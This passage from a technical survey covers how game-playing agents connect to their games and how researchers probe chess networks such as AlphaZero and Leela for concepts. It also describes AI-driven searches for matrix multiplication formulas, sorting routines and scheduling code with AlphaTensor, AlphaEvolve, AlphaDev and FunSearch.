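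Newer agents play many games with one model, and several use the same controls as a person. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent built from a small Gemini model and trained on ten 3D environments, including seven commercial games. The agent receives video frames and can use 96 keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The model writes its actions as structured text, which software converts into key presses. The agent completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA and came close to human performance on the games it had trained on.

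The builders wanted the agent to perceive and act as a human player does, which let them train it on recordings of people playing. Commercial games also rarely give other programs access to their internal state. An agent that needed a list of units would work in only a few games, while almost every computer game accepts a keyboard and mouse.

This choice makes success harder to check. A script can open a saved slide deck and read its title, but often no file records whether a game character has done what the user asked. For many tasks, the SIMA Team used software that reads messages on the screen. For others, they had five people watch each video and judge whether the agent had succeeded.

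*Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for low-level controls. A game-specific API needs its own instruction set, software and labelled data, so every new game adds work. The Game-TARS agent instead moves the mouse, clicks and presses keys. Because these operations are the same across games and other software, the team could combine more than 20,000 hours of play from different games with data from other computer work.

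This approach needs a lot of data. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, agents using these controls did no better in Minecraft than agents using higher-level screen actions. After training on more than 500 billion tokens, *Game-TARS* succeeded about twice as often as the previous best model on Minecraft tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because the final system also had far more data and other improvements.

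Low-level controls also produce very repetitive records. The agent acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and more than 90% of its recorded actions are the same as the one before, as when a player holds down a key to walk. A model trained on these records could score well by simply repeating itself. ByteDance Seed therefore gave the *k*-th action in a run of identical ones a weight of

(1/2)<sup>*k* − 1</sup>

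Ten steps of walking then count for about as much as two separate actions, and the model learns more from moments when a player does something new. An API with a "walk to the tree" command would not have this problem.

Whether or not the human interface suits a neural network, it has an advantage for these agents because people have already connected it to nearly every game and recorded a great deal of play with it. If most games came with a good API, builders would have less reason to train agents to press keys. Aggarwal and Welleck found little difference between buttons and text commands for the same operations, which suggests that capable models could switch without losing much.

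### Two ways to model the rules

A system can also plan by trying out moves before it makes them, which requires a model of how the game responds. AlphaZero used a simulator with the exact rules of chess, shogi and Go.

MuZero, from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, had to learn its own substitute. It has three parts. The first turns the observations so far into a vector, *s*<sup>0</sup>. The second takes a vector and a possible move *a*, and predicts the reward *r* and the next vector. The third uses a vector to estimate which moves are promising, *p*, and how well the game is likely to go, *v*:

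*s*<sup>0</sup> = *h*(observations)

(*r*<sup>*k*</sup>, *s*<sup>*k*</sup>) = *g*(*s*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, *a*<sup>*k*</sup>)

(*p*<sup>*k*</sup>, *v*<sup>*k*</sup>) = *f*(*s*<sup>*k*</sup>)

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies *g* three times and then *f*. Training compares the predicted rewards, moves and results with what happened in play and with the search's output. Training never requires a vector to describe the board, so no part of *s* has to correspond to a rook or a square, and MuZero plans entirely within this opaque representation.

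MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set new records on a set of 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's approach would have needed a simulator. But MuZero requires an enormous amount of play to learn. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that its model is less accurate at evaluating ways of playing it hasn't practised, which limits how much planning can improve on the way the system already plays.

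The other approach is to have a language model write the rules as a program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game and some recorded games, and asked for Python code that lists the legal moves, updates the state after a move and recognises the end of the game. For noughts and crosses, the first of these functions could be as simple as this:

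```
def legal_moves(board):
    return [i for i in range(9) if board[i] == ""]
```

The system runs the code on the recorded games. If the code predicts the wrong position, the language model receives the failed case and corrects the code. An ordinary search algorithm then uses the finished code to look ahead, much as AlphaZero used its simulator. For card games, the language model also writes functions that estimate the hidden cards from what the player has seen.

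Lehrach and colleagues tested this on ten games, half of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games, so Gemini could not have seen those rules in training. The agent that searched over its own code matched or outperformed Gemini choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games. Both players used the same language model, so the gain came from turning the rules into code and searching over it. The comparison did not include MuZero.

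The method did worst on gin rummy, a card game with complicated steps for ending and scoring a hand, because the language model failed to write accurate code for it. Stronger models will probably manage harder rules. The method also needs a game whose state is easy to represent in code, and a card game is much easier to represent this way than the moving picture of an Atari game.

Errors in the two kinds of model are also fixed differently. A programmer can find and correct the line of code that allows an illegal move, which improves every later search. MuZero has no such line to correct, so it usually needs more training when it misjudges a position. It can handle patterns that nobody knows how to write down, but for games with clear rules, readable code needs far less gameplay experience and works well with search.

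### Who chose the interface

People chose how each of these systems would connect to its game, for practical reasons. DeepMind wanted a fair match, OpenAI wanted affordable training, and the builders of general agents needed controls that worked in every game. *SIMA 2*'s success with a keyboard and mouse shows that a capable agent can manage with human controls, but not that it would choose them over a list of units.

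The systems had some freedom within these limits. AlphaStar chose where to point its camera and how long to wait before looking again, with an average wait of 370 milliseconds. Even with the whole map available, the early version switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, similar to the professionals, though it had learned from human games. Voyager chose which functions to add to its library. MuZero had the most freedom, because nobody specified what its internal vectors should contain. People could not read those vectors, but the rules still limited MuZero to ordinary chess moves.

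A better test of preference would give one agent both a keyboard and an API for the same game, with equal practice on each. Researchers would penalize the agent for the computing each interface uses and record which one it chooses as it improves. They would also have to introduce both gradually, because the agent might otherwise abandon one after a few bad attempts, as OpenAI Five could do with a new action.

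## What game-playing networks represent inside

MuZero's training never required its vectors to describe a board, but the vectors inside a game-playing network may still represent concepts that a chess player would recognise. AlphaZero is a good system for testing this because it learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play alone, reaching a superhuman level in all three. A language model that represents king safety may have learned the idea from chess books, whereas AlphaZero could only have found it by playing.

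AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network turns a position *z*<sup>0</sup> into two outputs:

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*z*<sup>0</sup>)

Here *p* gives a probability for each possible move, and *v* is the expected result of the game. The search uses both to explore likely continuations. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are random too. Training adjusts it to predict the moves the search favored and the results of the games, which makes the next games a little better. Each position passes through 20 main layers of the network, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations.

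### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that tries to predict a human concept from another network's activations. Take the bishop pair, which a player has as long as both bishops are on the board:

1. Researchers write a rule that gives 1 for a position with the bishop pair and 0 for one without it.
2. They run many positions through the trained network and record the activations at one layer.
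3. They fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the rule's answer.
4. They test the formula on new positions.
5. They repeat this for other layers, and for copies of the network saved earlier in training.

Some concepts have a numerical value *c*, such as how freely the pieces can move. The probe's prediction is then *ĉ* = *w*·*z* + *b*, where *z* holds the activations and *w* the fitted weights, and the usual score is

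*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average value *c̄* scores 0.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the concept from the positions of the pieces. Researchers also train probes on the raw input as a baseline, because the board already contains everything needed to compute any chess concept, and the network can only rearrange that information into a more usable form. If a probe does better on an inner layer than on the raw input, the network has computed something relevant to the concept.

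A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. In games where the side with the bishop pair is usually ahead, a probe for the bishop pair might succeed by reading who is ahead. A failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is missing, because the network may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its move changes.

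### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the network for chess concepts at every layer and at many stages of training. They took some of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose formula for judging positions contains a great deal of human chess knowledge. They added 116 of their own, such as pins, forks and details of pawn structure. The test positions came from 100,000 human games.

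Probes found many of the concepts in the network. Before about 16,000 of the million training steps, a probe at the tenth layer could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position, but from 64,000 steps onwards it could do so with an *r*² above 0.75. Probes predicted whether the opponent threatened checkmate with accuracy that rose all the way through the network, so the network takes account of the opponent's next move even before the search begins. Other concepts, including the balance of material (the value of each side's pieces), were easiest to detect in an early layer and much harder to detect after it. A few, mostly about pawns, never became predictable.

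AlphaZero learned chess in an order that a chess teacher would recognize. Material came first, and the network's values for the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books. King safety and mobility began to matter from about 32,000 training steps. Before seeing any of these measurements, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, looked at sample games between versions from different stages of training. He thought that the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version because it was better at evaluating material, and that the 64,000-step version improved mainly in evaluating king safety.

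Some of the probe's largest errors had a cause that any chess player can follow. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the predicted score was furthest from Stockfish's real one. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture like that because its search will deal with it, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

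AlphaZero's openings developed quite differently from human ones. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

White has 20 possible first moves, so the variety of first moves chosen at random is log<sub>2</sub> 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started at that level and narrowed to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs. Human openings became more varied over time, from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly all recorded games began by moving the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits among top players by the end of the twentieth century. The totals aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness, but the directions of change clearly differ.

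Separate runs of AlphaZero also came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs strongly preferred the Berlin defence, which players had long considered slightly inferior until Kramnik championed it. The other two preferred the traditional reply. But when McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second run, the human concepts developed very similarly. It seems that systems learning chess tend to develop certain concepts, but can differ in which they choose among moves that are about equally good.

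### Changing the activations

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) went beyond probing and tested what the activations do in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. They trained a second model to break each layer's computation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one square, rather than starting with a list of concepts. They looked at where each feature was active, guessed its meaning and checked the guess with a rule. One feature marked the player's own pawns and was right every time. Another marked pieces that a pawn could capture, with 97% precision.

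In one position, White could give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Without any search, the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. One feature marked the squares that Black's rook defended. It was active on g7, where a black knight blocked the rook, but not on h7, behind the knight. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, as expected if the rook now appeared to defend that pawn. When they switched off the feature that marked White's pawn on g2, the checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence and almost missed a win in one move.

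A probe could not have shown this. The evidence covers a few positions, and Lin and colleagues chose features they could interpret, though they also report some they couldn't.

### Looking for concepts that people don't have

AlphaZero may represent chess concepts that nobody has thought to probe for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find such concepts and teach them to top players. Most details here come from the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

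They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> those after *t* moves of a worse one. A concept is then a vector *v*, with as few large entries as possible, for which

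*v*·*z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> > *v*·*z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup>

at every step. The vector picks out something that the good plan increases and the bad plan doesn't. If the good plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Most vectors found this way are useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first was teachability. For each vector, they found other positions that fitted it and chose as a student an early version of AlphaZero that seldom picked the final version's move in those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the vector captured a real idea, this student should improve more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

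The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basis vectors from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from *k* vectors of one set or the other:

novelty(*k*) = error with human basis vectors − error with AlphaZero's basis vectors

They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. The score measures whether a concept is typical of positions in human games. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the idea is new to people.

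Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
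| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, trading nine points for six by the usual count. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The plan is surprising, but each step can be explained in ordinary chess terms. It is hard to say what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept, and the researchers could describe the shared idea only roughly.

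The test is weak evidence that the grandmasters learned those particular concepts. All four studied AlphaZero's lines for the concepts they were tested on, so there was no control group. The test with the early version of AlphaZero did have a control, the student trained on random positions. Grandmasters who had studied random AlphaZero positions might also have improved, just by learning to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less likely to improve this way, and they call the result a proof of concept. Luck also affects the scores, because each player had only about a dozen puzzles per round. The player who gained the most had started with zero, a score that could not fall.

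### Do human concepts fade in later layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue that networks become less human-like as they get closer to choosing a move. They probed an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations, whereas AlphaZero learned from self-play. They probed for six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 labelled positions. One was the knight outpost, an advanced square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away.

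In layers 2 and 5, probes typically detected the concepts with 70% to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give about 50% if positions with and without the concept were equally common. Lomasov and colleagues call the later representations "alien".

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. The most accurate type of probe averaged 82.1% on standard chess and 73.9% on Chess960. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They describe the overall drop as 10% to 20% and conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. But across all their concepts and probes, accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Part of the drop may have occurred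 because the probes were trained only on standard positions. The 73.9% average also means that much of what the probes had learned carried over to Chess960.

The fading has a simpler explanation than alien concepts. Late layers have to produce a move, and a move such as "queen takes h7" can be specified without reference to outposts or control of the centre. Two of the three types of probe used only the activations at the token from which the network estimates the move's probability, so they would miss a concept that had disappeared from that token but was still present in the other 78. Scores also declined for the third type, which used all the tokens, but it was the least accurate on standard chess, so its low scores may partly reflect a poor probe.

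Work on other networks supports this explanation. In Leela, Lin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on a move gradually concentrate on the squares where it starts and ends. By layer 14, nearly all the influence is there, and one feature marks the square the network is most likely to move to with 99.2% precision. McGrath and colleagues suggested a similar reason why information about material fades in AlphaZero: the network may use it in an intermediate calculation, then discard it or store it in a more complex form.

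Not all human concepts fade. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair is clearest in AlphaZero's middle to late layers, and the checkmate threats that McGrath and colleagues probed became easier to detect all the way through the network. These findings suggest that fading isn't a general rule, but they don't refute the 2025 result, because the networks and concepts differ.

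Late layers may still contain unfamiliar ideas. Schut and colleagues searched these layers because activations there varied more in AlphaZero's own games than in human games. At layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. To show that such ideas explain the fading, researchers would need to find something in a late layer that changes the choice of move and that players can't describe as information about the move itself.

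### Do researchers find only what they look for?

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that research of this kind gives a misleading picture. They write about language models, but the argument applies equally to chess. Let *M* be all the distinctions that a network represents and uses, and *H* the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The rest,

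*X* = *M* \ *H*,

consists of what they call xeno-representations. A probe can't find anything in *X*, because someone has to name the concept before training the probe. Methods that need no labels have a similar bias, since researchers usually judge them by whether people can name what they find. Published results are therefore a sample of *H* and say little about the size of *X*. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of alien life in such a large universe. Perhaps nobody has looked with the right instruments.

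Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument, but it adds little. A network with *N* possible internal states allows 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways of sorting those states into two groups, far more than anyone could describe. But ten light switches have 1,024 possible states, and so 2<sup>1024</sup> such groupings, and they have no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most groupings don't correspond to anything the network represents, so only experiments can settle what it does represent.

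The point about instruments is much stronger, but it concerns what researchers miss and gives no reason to doubt what they have found. Probes can fail, as they did for several pawn concepts. Changing Leela's rook feature also altered its choice of move as a player would expect. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so the most natural explanation for the human concepts in its network is that they help it play chess.

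Researchers have also started from the network's own representations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the 2022 journal version of McGrath and colleagues' study, reports several readable patterns found by a method that used no labels. The bias still applies, because people decided which patterns were readable. It applies least to the work of Schut and colleagues, who selected concepts that another network could learn before showing any to people. The grandmasters improved on most of these concepts, even though the researchers had trouble naming them. So people may be able to learn a concept that has no name. Failing to learn a concept from four examples also doesn't show that people can't learn it.

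Some unfamiliar features may represent finer versions of human concepts. When one of Leela's features is active, the position usually contains a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen, but the feature is active in only 11.6% of such positions. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides concepts like this one more finely than their rules do. A player could probably understand many of these subdivisions without having a word for them.

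Nobody has measured how much of a chess network's play depends on features that people can read. Researchers could draw a random sample of features, weighted by their influence on moves. One group of players would describe each feature, and another would use the descriptions to predict where it is active in new positions. Features whose activity nobody could predict would be candidates for *X*. Pierucci and colleagues similarly propose that researchers first locate a stable structure, then test its effects, and only afterwards ask what it means.

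### Unfamiliar reasons for ordinary moves

AlphaZero's designers gave its network a fixed table of 4,672 possible outputs, 73 for each square of the board. Whatever its activations contain, its decision is a chess move that anyone who knows the rules can write down and replay. The grandmasters' lessons depended on this. They studied positions and sequences of moves rather than vectors, so ordinary notation was enough to teach them ideas that had no names.

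Chess notation records moves but not the reasons for them. A player who reads that the bishop went to g5 and then back to e3 can check that both moves were legal, but may think they wasted a turn until a queen sacrifice several moves later shows their purpose. A log of an agent's shell commands can also leave out the agent's reasons.

The output format also affects what a network represents internally. Leela's final calculation scores each move from the activations on its start and end squares, and features in the late layers concentrate on those squares. The layers closest to the output are among the easiest to interpret because people designed the move format. Earlier layers are less constrained by it, and AlphaZero apparently developed concepts of its own there, although its output was still limited to ordinary moves.

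## Programs and proofs found by AI

A search for programs or proofs has much more freedom than AlphaZero, which chose from a fixed list of chess moves, because programs and proofs can be any length. If the search rewards only speed or correctness, it may produce something that works but nobody can follow. Researchers have run such searches over lists of coefficients, processor instructions, ordinary Python and formal proofs. Matrix multiplication is a good case for comparing these forms, because several systems have worked on it using different ones.

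### Seven products instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, *A* and *B*, the usual method adds two products for each entry of the result *C*, such as *c*<sub>11</sub> = *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>11</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>21</sub>. The four entries take eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven:

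```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4
c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

Coming up with the seven products is much harder than checking that they work, which takes only school algebra. For *c*<sub>12</sub>, for example, *m*<sub>3</sub> + *m*<sub>5</sub> expands to *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>12</sub> − *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub> + *a*<sub>11</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub> + *a*<sub>12</sub>*b*<sub>22</sub>, and the middle terms cancel.

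Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For *N* × *N* matrices, applying the method repeatedly reduces the work from about *N*<sup>3</sup> operations to about *N*<sup>2.81</sup>.

### A game whose moves are formulas

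Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such formulas into a game for one player. They wrote each product as three lists of numbers. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's *m*<sub>3</sub> becomes

*u* = (1, 0, 0, 0), *v* = (0, 1, 0, −1), *w* = (0, 1, 0, 1)

The list *u* selects *a*<sub>11</sub>, *v* selects *b*<sub>12</sub> − *b*<sub>22</sub>, and *w* adds their product to *c*<sub>12</sub> and *c*<sub>22</sub>. A 4 × 4 × 4 block of zeros and ones, the tensor *T*, records which products of single entries belong in which part of the answer. A formula with *R* multiplications is correct if

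*T* = Σ<sub>*r*=1</sub><sup>*R*</sup> *u*<sup>(*r*)</sup> ⊗ *v*<sup>(*r*)</sup> ⊗ *w*<sup>(*r*)</sup>

where ⊗ multiplies every combination of entries from the three lists.

The game starts from *T*. On each move, the player chooses three lists and subtracts their combined product from the tensor. If the player reaches a block of zeros, the moves add up to a correct formula. The player loses one point per move, so the formula with the fewest multiplications scores highest. The rules allow only a few coefficients, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, but most interesting matrix sizes still have more than 10<sup>12</sup> possible moves.

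AlphaTensor, the system that plays this game, extends AlphaZero. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one with 76 multiplications, four fewer than the previous record. It also found more than 14,000 essentially different formulas with 49 multiplications for the 4 × 4 case. The only one known before was Strassen's method applied twice.

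People could sometimes learn from the coefficients. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's formulas for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices (whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal) by a vector. They extended the pattern to matrices of every size and proved that the resulting method always works.

### Editing the program that searches

AlphaEvolve doesn't choose coefficients itself. It edits a program that looks for them, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The system then repeats four steps:

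1. It takes an earlier program from a database, along with others that scored well.
2. It shows these and their scores to a language model, which proposes edits as pieces of code to find and replace.
3. It runs the edited program and scores it.
4. It adds promising programs to the database.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a program that used a standard numerical method to adjust the lists *u*, *v* and *w* until their sum was close to *T*. Over 15 rounds of edits, it added random noise to help the program explore and a penalty to push the coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The scoring function rounded the coefficients before checking them, so a formula that was only approximately right did not count.

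Programs evolved by AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method, this one works in ordinary arithmetic. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system matched the best known results for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved on them for 14.

AlphaTensor searched with an opaque network, while AlphaEvolve searched with Python that an engineer can read. Both produced lists of coefficients that anyone can check by multiplying them out. The Python shows how the search explored, but it doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. *ResearchEVO* (2026) objects that no human can explain why AlphaEvolve's coefficients are optimal. That is a very high standard, since nobody knows the smallest possible number of multiplications even for 3 × 3 matrices.

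Other researchers can use a formula without understanding where it came from. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used AlphaEvolve's published formulas as the starting point for a different kind of search. It reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix from 66 to 64. AlphaEvolve had reached 63 for this size, but only with complex numbers.

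The latest result is much harder to check by hand. The best possible method for multiplying two very large *N* × *N* matrices takes about *N*^ω steps, and theorists want to know the value of ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. It used an optimisation problem in which any solution that meets the constraints proves an upper bound. A new optimisation program achieved about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve achieved the rest by editing that program.

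The previous record's solution had about 25,000 adjustable numbers, and the new one has about 7 million. A schoolchild can check Strassen's formula, but only a computer can check the new solution. The new solution uses the same ordinary mathematical notation as Strassen's formula, but it is too long for people to read.

### Sorting in assembly language

A processor runs simple instructions, such as copying a value from one place to another. Assembly language represents these instructions as text, one per line. Programmers can read it, but most prefer to write in a language such as C++ and let a compiler translate their code.

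*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, another extension of AlphaZero, which wrote short sorting routines directly in assembly. Large sorting programs call such routines repeatedly. Each move added one instruction to the routine, and the reward depended on whether the routine sorted test inputs correctly and on its length or running time. Because the routines sorted only a few values, the tests could include every possible order.

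| Routine | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 values | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 values | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 values | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 values | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 values | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 values | 115 | 63 |

In a routine for sorting three values, AlphaDev saved an instruction by computing only the smaller of *A* and *B*, where the existing code computed the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C*. This works because an earlier step had already ensured that *B* was no larger than *C*. AlphaDev's routine for up to four values has a different structure from the human one. It sorts the first three values, then uses a shortened procedure to put the fourth in place.

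A shorter routine isn't always faster when it contains branches, so Mankowitz and colleagues also trained AlphaDev on measured running times. The resulting routines for variable numbers of values took about 4% to 6% less time than the human benchmarks.

AlphaDev searched for sorting routines in assembly, a language close to the machine's own instructions. The researchers translated its routines for exactly three, four and five values into C++, which other programmers use. These routines are now in the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software.

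AlphaEvolve has also edited code that developers use for finding bugs but rarely change directly. Novikov and colleagues gave it the intermediate code that a compiler had produced for running attention, a central calculation in language models, on a graphics processor (GPU). AlphaEvolve made the attention calculation 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. The system compared each edit with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss errors that occur only in rare cases, so experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

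### Programs that engineers can read

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searched for short Python functions that construct mathematical objects. A program that builds an object can be much shorter than a list of its parts, especially if the object is symmetrical, and a mathematician can read the program for ideas. On the cap set problem, which asks for a large set of points with no three in a line, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs, used it to narrow a later search, and improved the result again.

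FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of several hundred lines. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a construction works best for very symmetrical objects, and that evolving a search program works better for others. They often gave each new search program about 1,000 seconds to improve the best object found so far, so several programs could contribute in turn to the final object.

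Reading the final program this method produces may explain little. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check the arrangement by calculating the distances between the spheres' centres, but the search program doesn't give a simple rule for where they go.

AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is much easier to follow. Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each job. A machine that runs out of memory while most of its processors are free wastes those processors. AlphaEvolve produced this function to score the available machines:

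```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free, the job would use half of each, so the machine's score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with 4 processors and 32 GB free scores −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The job goes to the machine with the higher score, which here is the first, because its free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. A programmer can work this out from the code, although the code confusingly uses the name "residual" for the share of free resources that the job would take.

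The function recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet. Google preferred it to a system trained by deep reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could interpret, debug and predict it more easily. An improvement to a chip circuit was written in Verilog, the language that hardware engineers already use, and Novikov and colleagues say this made the engineers more willing to trust it. Both choices are evidence about what companies want to deploy.

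### Code that grows when only the score counts

Long before language models, researchers used genetic programming, which changes and combines programs at random and keeps the ones that score best. The programs tended to fill up with useless code, such as a step that adds zero or a branch that never runs. This growth is known as bloat. One explanation is that useless code protects a program, because a random change is then more likely to fall on code that has no effect.

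A language model makes edits that resemble a programmer's, so its programs may grow less. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems, and each run had 100 rounds of edits. In a typical mathematical run, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. The contest programs started long and stayed about the same length.

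That is mild compared with classic bloat, but the mathematical programs also ended up with 1.70 times as many numerical constants. A reader may understand every line and still not know why a program uses 0.37 instead of 0.4. Adjusting such numbers was the most common type of edit. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, tuned only their constants, with 24 trials for each, and improved 22 of them. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the tuned program with the best one from the whole run, the tuned program did as well or better. Much of the late progress in the mathematical runs may therefore involve no new idea that a reader could find in the code.

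About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. Adding deleted lines back wastes effort during the search but, unlike bloat, doesn't necessarily leave useless code in the final program.

Edits that added an outside software library were the most strongly associated with higher scores, and their odds of improving the score were 3.58 times as high. The figure rests on only 104 edits, and the automatic labels were least reliable for this category. Still, it suggests that a model free to write all the code itself often does better by calling a library that people have written.

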